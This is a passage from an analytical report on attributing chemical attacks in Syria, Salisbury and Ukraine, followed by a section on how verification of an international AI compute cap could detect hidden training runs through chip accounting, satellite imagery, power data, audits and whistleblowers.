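To find the base, the team listed 13 airfields within range. Rebels held six of them, and the team ruled out Aleppo's airport as too close to the front line for a chemical mission against a distant target. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four of the remaining six around that time. Witnesses, including at least five "spotters" who watched for aircraft and warned people nearby, pointed to Hama, one of the four.

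In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team the flight records for Hama on the day of the attack. They show no Mi-8/17 taking off at a matching time. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the official log would fit Syrian practice. That may well be true, but it means a matching entry would have supported the finding while a missing one does not count against it. The records are best treated as evidence neither for nor against the finding.

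The team also had recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to Hama's control tower, but could not authenticate them. The case for Hama therefore depends mainly on ruling out alternatives and on the spotters, whose network around the base was new and not yet fully working. That case meets the "reasonable grounds" standard, but the evidence that a helicopter dropped the cylinder is much stronger.

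The team had documents and at least one witness showing that the air force had lent several of Hama's helicopters to the Tiger Forces. It also had information that Syria's General Command had delegated the authority to use chlorine to commanders in the field, and that the head of Air Force Intelligence passed the commanders' requests to the units that loaded the weapons. This information describes how an order would normally have travelled. The team could not trace the order for this attack, but it found no sign of a rogue unit. The published report blacks out the names of the officers and of the president who fled in December 2024.

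### Nine years, and no visit to the site

Most of the delay came before the team could start. The Fact-Finding Mission did not report on the October 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita until January 2022, more than five years later, and the team could not begin without that report. The team then took another two years to open the case, in March 2024, and 21 months to complete it. Splitting the work between two bodies had already slowed the Khan Shaykhun investigation by almost three months.

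Assad fell nine months into the team's work. In February 2025 one of its members entered Syria for the first time, with the OPCW's director-general, and the new president promised full access. The team returned in June and September to meet officials and collect documents.

The team did not go to Kafr Zeita, citing security and logistics. Its experts also thought a visit would add little after so long, especially as the area had suffered further damage. They were surely right about chemical traces. Measurements at the point of impact might still have been useful, because the trajectory work relied on satellite data for the slope of the ground. But documents and officials in Damascus were more likely to reveal who gave the order, and the team was right to put them first.

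### Suspension, reinstatement and trials

The team's findings had consequences for Syria well before Assad fell. In April 2021, shortly after the Saraqib report, the OPCW's members voted to suspend Syria's rights in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Russia and China voted against the suspension but could not block it.

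The penalty was mild, and Assad's government still gave the team nothing useful in response to its requests about Douma and later Kafr Zeita. Syria recovered its voting rights only in July 2026, 19 months after the change of government. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026).

Individuals have yet to answer for the attacks as the state did. Syria is now moving towards trials, and Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee with using chemical weapons only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The convention requires every member to make the acts it prohibits crimes under domestic law. Syria had not done so as of July 2025, so prosecutors may have to rely on other charges, such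 as murder.

The team must share its files with the UN body that prepares cases from the Syrian war. For Kafr Zeita, those files would give a prosecutor a date, a place, a weapon and a list of the injured. To convict anyone, the prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who loaded the cylinder, who flew the helicopter or who gave the order.

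## Salisbury and Ukraine: the victim state investigates

International bodies had to name the attackers in Syria because the Syrian government was the main suspect. But a government that believes a foreign state has attacked it usually controls the scene, has its own police and wants an investigation. It can name the culprit itself and ask the OPCW to confirm part of the evidence, as Britain did after a poisoning in Salisbury in 2018 and Ukraine has done since 2024.

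The UK and Ukraine both used a technical assistance visit, in which staff from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat collect and analyse evidence that a state offers them. The legal basis is a short clause in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows the Secretariat to give members technical help. The state that requests the visit also decides what to ask the staff.

### What Britain asked the OPCW to check

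On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, a city in southern England. Skripal was a former colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. He had spied for Britain and moved there after a prisoner exchange in 2010. Father and daughter both survived, as did a police officer who fell ill after going to Skripal's house. The defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union.

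On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She said the Russian state had either carried out the attack or lost control of its nerve agent, and gave Moscow until the end of the next day to explain which. Moscow offered no explanation, and on 14 March she said the Russian state was culpable and expelled 23 diplomats. Police had not yet named a suspect, and no laboratory outside Britain had confirmed what the poison was.

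Britain asked the OPCW only whether Porton Down had identified the chemical correctly. The OPCW team took its own samples in Salisbury and drew blood from all three patients, after a judge gave permission on behalf of the unconscious Skripals. It also received portions of the British samples for comparison. Its public summary of 12 April confirmed the British identification and described the chemical as very pure. The OPCW named the chemical only in a confidential report to member states, and did not address who had made or used the poison.

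The purity suggested a capable laboratory but not a particular country. It also left chemists few clues to the agent's origin, because they trace a chemical partly through its impurities, as they did with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said in April that his scientists had not established where the agent was made. The accusation therefore depended on intelligence about Russia's weapons and motives, most of it secret.

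In June two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died in July. Her partner had given her a perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. A second OPCW visit confirmed that the agent was the same chemical as in Salisbury. But the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather, and the OPCW could not tell from the impurities whether the agent in the two cases came from the same batch.

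### Russia asks to join the investigation

Russia objected that Britain had ignored the convention's procedure. Article IX gives a state ten days to answer a formal request for clarification, but May had allowed little more than one. Russia also asked for a sample of the poison and proposed a joint investigation. On 4 April the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

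The complaint about the deadline had some merit, since waiting ten days would have done Britain little harm. The proposed joint investigation was much harder to justify, because it would have given the main suspect a say in how police handled evidence and witnesses, including a former spy whom someone had just tried to kill.

Investigators can let an accused state check the evidence without giving it control. In 2013 Syrian representatives watched the handover of samples from Ghouta. A similar arrangement for Salisbury would have made it harder for Russia to claim that someone had tampered with the samples.

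Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, soon claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent, in material from Salisbury. The OPCW explained that its laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to test the outside laboratories. The Swiss result showed that this check had worked.

### How investigators found the suspects

Contamination was strongest at the Skripals' front door, so the police searched for people who had been near the house on 4 March, the day of the attack. They went through about 11,000 hours of security camera footage and compared it with travel records. This led them to two men who had flown from Moscow to London on 2 March with Russian passports in the names of Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The men had gone to Salisbury on 3 March and again on 4 March, when cameras recorded them close to the house at about midday. They flew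 home that evening. Tests found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room.

Prosecutors announced charges on 5 September, and May told Parliament that intelligence agencies had identified both men as GRU officers. A week later the men appeared on the Russian channel RT and said they had gone to Salisbury as tourists to see the cathedral. Their story was hard to believe, but they confirmed that they had been in the city on both days, so Russia could no longer plausibly argue that Britain had faked the footage.

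Britain did not publish its evidence that the men worked for the GRU. Two investigative groups, Bellingcat and The Insider, searched leaked Russian databases. They found that the two men's passports had almost consecutive numbers, and that one man's file included an instruction not to give out information. By October they had identified the men as Anatoliy Chepiga, a decorated colonel, and Alexander Mishkin, a military doctor. They later identified a third officer, Denis Sergeev, whom British prosecutors charged in 2021.

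Leaked data is hard to use as evidence because outsiders often cannot check who supplied it or whether anyone altered it. The researchers reduced the risk of relying on false records by comparing databases that had leaked at different times, some of them years before the attack. Nobody could have planted a false record in those older databases to frame men who were not yet suspects. British police later confirmed all three names.

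Russia does not extradite its citizens, so no criminal court has heard the case. The fullest public examination of the evidence was the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, led by Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge. He reported in December 2025 that the three men were GRU officers who had tried to kill Skripal and that their actions caused Sturgess's death. He concluded that President Vladimir Putin "must have" authorised the operation. Russia rejected the findings.

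The inquiry was more independent than a police force or a minister, but it was still a British body examining a British accusation. It could not rule on criminal liability, and it heard some evidence in secret. The conclusion about Putin is the hardest for outsiders to assess. The OPCW's investigators declined to say who ordered the Kafr Zeita attack, but Hughes inferred who ordered the one in Salisbury, perhaps because of the secret evidence. The case against the three officers is much easier to check because it includes camera footage, travel records and two suspects' own account of where they were.

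### Tear gas at the front

In Ukraine, the main chemical in dispute is CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it, but the convention bans using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". Armies can use tear gas to drive soldiers out of shelter and then shoot them in the open.

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of violations since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The United Kingdom's *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2022) reported that Russia had circulated more than 20 diplomatic notes accusing Ukraine by the end of that year, and called the accusations baseless. The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* reported that in May 2024 the OPCW still considered both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated".

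Ukraine then began giving samples to the OPCW. The first case concerned a border guard post near Illinka, a village in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Five guards said that on 20 September 2024 they heard a drone approach and, a few minutes later, an object hit the ground. A soldier who went to look found a grenade in the trench. He noticed a pungent smell, his eyes watered for about five minutes, and his nose was blocked for about twenty.

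Ukrainian security service investigators arrived on 22 September, about 43 hours after the guards reported the object. They filmed the scene and collected the grenade and two soil samples. An OPCW team later received the sealed samples in Ukraine, conducted four private interviews and documented messages about the grenade on witnesses' phones. OPCW (2024) reported that two designated laboratories found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. One also found a very low level of CS in the control sample, taken from soil about ten metres away, but the tear gas could easily have drifted that far along a trench.

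The OPCW's second report covered three more incidents in October 2024, two at the same post near Illinka and one near Mariivka. All four grenades contained CS, but plants 20 metres from the Mariivka grenade did not. The report was more careful about digital evidence than the first, in which the OPCW had said that metadata, the technical information stored in a photo or video file, identified the time and place of recording "with certainty". The second report rightly dropped those words, since one type of camera had stamped the wrong date on its videos after a battery change, and the team could not verify when a witness had photographed one of the grenades (OPCW, 2025). The team checked the videos against footage from other cameras.

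In June 2025 a third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out*, again confirmed CS in grenades, soil and plants, and found traces of it on a drone's frame.

None of these reports identified who had used the gas. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the secretariat told member states that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". It only had to determine whether the grenades had been found at the front.

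The visits also confirmed less than the one to Salisbury because Ukraine had collected all the samples itself. The seals, films and paperwork that the OPCW checked made it much harder to swap a sample after collection, but they could not show what had happened to the grenade during the 43 hours before investigators arrived.

### A provision that nobody had used

In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) asked the OPCW's director-general for an independent mechanism to identify those responsible. So far it has received only help with its own investigation.

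A less well-known part of the June 2018 decision that led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team for Syria allows any member investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory to ask the secretariat for technical expertise in identifying the perpetrators. Ukraine was the first state to use this provision, according to h.ua's *Russian Colonel Under Suspicion over the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2026).

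The provision had gone unused for years partly because it applies only to attacks in a country whose government wants the culprit found. Syria's government was the suspect in most of the attacks there, and Britain had asked for help with Salisbury three months before the provision existed. The earlier visits to Ukraine did not rely on it because they dealt only with the chemical and the handling of the evidence.

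### From a grenade to an army

On 17 November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW circulated Ukraine's report on the Illinka attack to all 193 member states. Ukraine's investigation was the first to link the use of CS tear gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

Investigators concluded that a Mavic 3 drone had dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade on the post, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). They traced the grenade's production and supply, and found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops.

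The drone model is weak evidence because both armies fly this commercial type. The grenade is better evidence because it carried Cyrillic markings ending in "24". If that is the year of manufacture, the grenade cannot have come from old Soviet stocks in Ukraine. But soldiers capture enemy weapons, so a Russian grenade does not prove that a Russian dropped it. In other cases, Ukraine has accused Russian forces of erasing factory markings, which would make it harder to establish even where a grenade was made.

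The location also points to Russia. Witnesses told the OPCW that Russian troops were about eight kilometres away across a dry river, and that Russian drones often flew over. The guards at Illinka heard a drone but did not see it drop anything, so the video matters a great deal. If it is genuine and shows this attack, a source friendly to Russia has published evidence against Russian forces. In 2023, Meduza reported a similar case, in which a Kremlin-backed news channel showed Russian troops using tear gas grenades.

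Two days after the report came out, Ukrainian prosecutors formally named Colonel Petr Popov, commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that he planned and ordered attacks in which Russian troops dropped at least seven CS grenades near Illinka and Mariivka between September 2024 and January 2025. No court has tested the allegation.

### What the OPCW endorsed

The secretariat reviewed how Ukrainian investigators had collected samples, examined digital evidence and maintained the chain of custody, and found that their procedures met its standards. It did not adopt Ukraine's conclusion about who was responsible, though headlines about an OPCW-backed investigation can easily give readers the impression that it did.

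| Claim about Illinka | Who established it | Did the OPCW confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The grenade and nearby soil contained CS | Two designated laboratories | Yes |
| Investigators handled the evidence properly | OPCW secretariat | Yes |
| A drone dropped the grenade | Ukraine, from witnesses and video | No |
| Russian forces flew the drone | Ukraine | No |
| A named colonel ordered the attack | Ukrainian prosecutors | No |

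The secretariat had helped to teach those procedures before it judged them. Ukraine (2024) had thanked it for training Ukrainian experts to take samples in chemical weapons investigations. The training probably improved the evidence, but it also made the secretariat a less independent judge.

The endorsement also covers only a small part of what Ukraine alleges. Ukraine says Russian forces used riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals in about 14,000 cases, and it told member states that troops had needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them. One well-documented attack makes the broader allegation more believable but does not confirm the total.

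### Russia's rebuttal and the other states

Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The OPCW did not vouch for the part of the case he disputes. Its secretariat approved Ukraine's procedures for examining digital evidence but did not certify that any particular video was genuine.

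If the channel has disappeared, its original post is harder to check. Analysts could still compare the video with the footage that Ukrainian investigators shot in the trench two days after the attack, which the OPCW has authenticated. A match would show where the video was filmed, but it would not completely rule out staging, because Ukraine controlled the trench. Evidence that the post appeared before Ukrainian investigators had any reason to promote it would help more, as would a copy saved at the time by someone outside Ukraine.

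Tarabrin had already attacked the earlier visits. *Russia Questions the Honesty of OPCW Experts* (Balakirev, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he questioned the honesty of the experts who "took these samples" and complained that the secretariat had still not named a culprit. But Ukraine, not the experts, had taken the samples, and that would have been a better thing to criticise. Russia had also voted in 2018 against letting the OPCW name perpetrators, so it was faulting the organisation for not doing something that Russia considers illegal.

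On 25 November, 34 countries, including Ukraine, and the European Union called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot-control agents in the war (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). They also wanted the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators. Even Ukraine's supporters therefore want an international finding as well as a national one.

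### An investigator with a side

A victim state's greatest advantage is access. Ukrainian investigators reached the trench within two days, whereas international investigators never reached the crater at Khan Shaykhun. British police could search a hotel room and demand airline records, which no OPCW team can do. This access also produces evidence that can identify individuals, and both countries named suspects.

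Speed is a less consistent advantage of having the victim state investigate. Ukraine secured the evidence quickly but took 26 months to publish its attribution. Britain accused Russia within ten days, before it had most of the evidence that now makes its case convincing. The accusation proved well founded, but it would have been very hard to withdraw if the police had later found evidence that contradicted it.

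The obvious weakness is that the investigator is a party to the dispute. Ukraine is at war with Russia and needs foreign support, so it has a strong motive to find Russia responsible. A government in that position can mislead without fabricating anything, by choosing which incidents to submit and leaving out samples that tested negative or witnesses who were unsure. Checks on the chain of custody would not reveal this selection. An AI company investigating an incident that involves its own systems would have a similar conflict of interest.

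Salisbury is the stronger case because much of the important evidence did not depend on trusting Britain. OPCW inspectors took their own samples, independent researchers worked from Russian records, and the suspects said they had been in the city. At Illinka, outsiders have confirmed the identity of the chemical and the handling of the evidence, but the link to Russian forces still depends mainly on Ukraine's investigation and a disputed video. Russia is the most likely culprit, given the grenade, the location and the repeated attacks on the same post. A neutral investigator with access to the original video and the supply records could make the finding much harder to dismiss.

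### Russia's own request

Russia has now asked for a technical assistance visit under the same clause of Article VIII to investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals, and talks on the visit were under way in late November, according to Sputnik's *Moscow Is Actively Cooperating with the OPCW* (2026). Fenin (2026) reported in the newspaper Izvestia that Russia expects the experts in 2027.

Russia's accusations against Ukraine include two attacks in the Donetsk region, on 6 January and 17 April 2026, with munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War (Aleshin, 2026, *Russia Awaits the OPCW's Reaction*). In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using the same chemical. Ukraine denies possessing chemical weapons or using riot-control agents in war.

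The OPCW has good reason to treat the Russian request as it treated Ukraine's, with the same checks on seals, witnesses and laboratories. Any visit would have the same limits, because confirming a chemical in a sample supplied by Russia would not show that Ukraine had used it. If Russia then asked for help in naming a perpetrator, the secretariat would have to decide whether the 2018 provision applied, since it covers attacks on a state's own territory and Donetsk is part of Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed.

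## A hidden training run: what evidence it would leave

A large secret training run needs thousands of chips. Buying, powering, cooling and repairing them leaves evidence, though none of it would be as obvious as the grenade in a trench that investigators started from in Ukraine.

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 operations, which is within the range of current proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds four that set a firm ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

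Three longer works examine how to check compliance with such a limit: Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes six layers of checks; and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative. All three rely on much the same evidence.

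| Evidence | Who holds it | How a violator could fake or erase it | Access an investigator needs | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmakers, cloud companies, customs | Smuggling, front companies, false reports of scrapped chips | Production and sales records, chip counts on site | Yes |
| Power and heat | Electricity companies, the site itself | Private generators, or a factory next door with a similar load | Electricity records | Yes, for large sites |
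| Satellite images | Commercial firms, governments | Many small sites, or buildings that look ordinary | None from the accused | Yes, for large sites |
| Chip and network logs | The data centre's operator | Missing or invented entries, tampered chips | Entry to the site, equipment that both sides trust | Mostly research |
| Staff | The people themselves | Threats, secrecy agreements, telling few people | A safe way to report, private interviews | Yes |
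| The finished model | The developer | Keeping it in-house or deleting it | The model and its training records | Partly |

### A chip balance

Inspectors could compare the number of AI chips made with the number found in known data centres, a material balance like the one UN inspectors drew up for Iraq's missiles.

A hypothetical training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips would take about 290 days. This assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the run achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Together, the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in 25 million seconds.

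Suppose a country has a million such chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The missing 20,000 could finish the run in about 145 days. The agreement would also have to specify how to count operations. An H100 performs about twice as many per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarser number format, so a run in that format could take half as long.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

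To rule out a year-long run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8,000 chips, or one in 2,500. In Iraq, inspectors accounted for all but two of 819 missiles, an excellent result. The same rate would leave about 49,000 AI chips unaccounted for, enough to finish the run in two months if they were as fast as the chip in the illustration.

A missing chip is weak evidence of a violation. It may have failed, or a small company may have bought it second-hand. Treating a gap in the accounts as proof of a secret programme would repeat the error governments made over Iraq in 2003.

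New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because so few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory these chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. They also point out that a violator could spread one training run over many sites, so finding a single large building might not be enough.

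Inspectors could already count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to show that none leave. In a less intrusive method, still being researched, each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where it was. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device, leave that device at the declared address and move the chip.

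### Power, heat and small buildings

The 10,000 chips in the illustration would draw about 10 megawatts continuously. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that is about the smallest site that satellite images reliably reveal. They rely on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in such images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

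The limit comes from cooling. A site with 10,000 chips needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. With 100 chips, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records can likewise show investigators where to look, but not what the electricity is for. AI chips draw a steady load, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls at night. But paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Investigators would also need the electricity company's help, which is unlikely if the suspect is the government that controls it.

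Other traces are public. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests combining records of imports, building permits, job advertisements and water use. Such a search could find a careless company, but a government preparing a secret site could classify its permits and recruit quietly.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a violator is actively hiding them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At the speed in the illustration, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a leading model.

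### Horinger: an estimate from above

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the group made the estimate from satellite images and public documents.

The analysts counted the cooling units on each building and noted their type and size. One part of the campus had almost identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to house powerful AI chips. They estimated from the cooling on the remaining four buildings that the computers inside could use up to 286 megawatts.

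They then had to decide which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, a sign that the blades were moving, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating.

Satellite images do not show which chips are inside, so the analysts inferred the type from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. They estimated 105,000 chips of one model and 8,000 of another, equivalent in performance to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

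At the speed in the illustration, 81,000 H100s would take 36 days to perform 10^26 operations. The low end of the interval gives 80 days, and the high end gives 20. Even the lowest estimate would justify an inspection, since the site could break the limit within three months. But the images don't show what the chips are computing. Huawei's documents describe the servers as suitable for both training models and running them for users, and an agreement might allow one but not the other.

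Horinger was also an easy test because nobody was hiding it. Work began after an official ceremony, and a local government announced when one building was complete. The chip estimate depends on sales figures, so it is not a fully independent check on them. If Huawei had secretly made more chips than analysts thought, or sent them elsewhere, the images of Horinger might look the same.

The timing is approximate too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the group's record of the site, shows one building still unfinished on 5 March 2026 and operating on 12 May. The gap of almost ten weeks is longer than the 36 days the whole site would now need for the run. More frequent images would narrow the gap but still show only that the building was running.

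### Inside a known data centre

A company could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre that inspectors already know about by recording it as something else.

Scher and Thiergart describe a check called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few to have allowed a violation. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, leaving 10% of the hours unverified would be equivalent to hiding 10,000 chips.

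Three of the six verification layers proposed by Baker and colleagues would help check the register. Security features in the chips could record traces of the chips' activity. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, could show whether the traffic fits the declared work. Sensors could measure electricity use, which inspectors would compare with the amount the declared work should need.

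Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit to its records in advance and that inspectors then check a random sample. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that favours strict limits on AI development.) A small sample can be enough to detect rare falsification. If an operator had falsified 1% of its entries and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false entry.

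That calculation assumes that the records cover every chip and that repeating a job reliably exposes a false entry, both of which are hard to ensure. The same job can give slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors need to know how much variation to expect when nobody has cheated. An operator could also design a false job to pass a partial check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems. They expect that violators will be able to get around the technical layers until much more research and construction is done, although some of the chip features those layers need are already common.

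Simpler restrictions might make some of this unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and severely limiting the data that can pass between groups. A chatbot could still answer users because text contains little data, but training across many groups would be very inefficient. Inspectors would need to visit the site and monitor the cables but wouldn't need to read the company's code.

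Many companies and governments would object to closer checks because data centres contain trade secrets and, in some cases, military work. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argues that under a US-China agreement on declaring large training runs, each extra check could expose valuable information, while attempts to protect that information would leave more uncertainty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes this access as comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Accepting inspectors sent by a rival government would be much harder than arranging such access for evaluators the company has chosen.

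### People who would know

Inspectors can't use network taps or power sensors at a site they haven't found, but someone who works there could tell them where it is. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre involves many people, including researchers, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians.

A violator can make its chips harder to detect by satellite by spreading them over many small sites, but more people then have to know about the sites. The 20,000 missing chips in the illustration would fill 200 containers of 100 chips each. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a hypothetical network with tens of thousands of sites, which technicians would have to visit for setup and repairs. It argues that a violator could never guarantee that all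 the technicians would keep quiet.

Simple arithmetic supports that argument if people decide independently. If 400 people each had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%. With 50 people, it is 39%. But a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them all with the same punishment, so their decisions would not be independent. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat for about fifteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, whereas the run in the illustration takes 145 days. An insider's report might therefore come too late to prevent the violation, though it could still identify who was responsible.

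Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain to work, because their success depends heavily on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Interviews have the same weakness, but investigators can check separate accounts for contradictions if the interviews are private and the employer has not chosen the witnesses.

The protection people need depends on whom they are accusing. An employee who reports a company needs a law against dismissal and a government willing to enforce it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. But it covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. A cooling technician who noticed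 an undeclared hall full of chips would have to rely on other laws.

Such laws are little help to someone reporting their own government. Pasechnik, Ken Alibek and Hussein Kamel all told what they knew after leaving their countries. An AI agreement would need a way for witnesses to report to someone abroad, and probably an offer of asylum for them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as organisers of a secret project to catch researchers or chip owners willing to take part. Stings could work against private groups but would do little against a government's own project.

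Rewards would bring in more reports, including false ones. Someone hoping for asylum or money would have the same incentive to please an interviewer as the refugees in the yellow rain case. The most useful reports would therefore contain details that others can check, such as an address or the serial numbers of chips. Inspectors could use these reports to decide where to look, as Hans Blix used intelligence in Iraq.

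### Guessing the compute from the model

A company that used its finished model only internally could hide it from outsiders. If the company released the model, outsiders could test its capabilities but would struggle to work out how much compute its training took.

Anthropic's disclosures on 4 December 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to estimate how much compute a model used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

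Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that training one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he revised several assumptions, including the models' size and the number format used in training, and roughly halved his estimate of the number of chips involved. His reply appears in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, which discusses what the news means for international agreements.

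Under a cap of 10^26 operations, estimates like these could have led to a false accusation. Horinger does not contradict this, because Epoch AI was estimating a site's computing capacity. A company divides that capacity among experiments, users and several training runs, and outsiders cannot tell from the size of a building how much went into one model. They need the operator's records. Outsiders learned Anthropic's figure because the company chose to publish it.

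The way companies train models makes the inference harder still. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The three were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

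A model can also become more capable through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. An unexpectedly strong model might therefore come from an illegal run, a better method or distillation. Its strength is a good reason to ask for the training records, but it does not show that the developer broke a limit on compute.

### How progress weakens a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

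A violator would therefore need fewer chips each year. The 290-day run in the illustration needs 10,000 chips now, but it would need about 1,700 after one year and 280 after two. A site with 10,000 chips needs conspicuous cooling, while 280 chips would fit in three shipping containers. Efficiency may not keep improving this fast, particularly if an agreement also restricted the experiments researchers use to find better methods. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the run would need 2,500 chips after two years, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

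If governments left the cap at 10^26 operations, companies could eventually legally build the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. If they lowered it to keep up, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system, because inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about when the cap falls.

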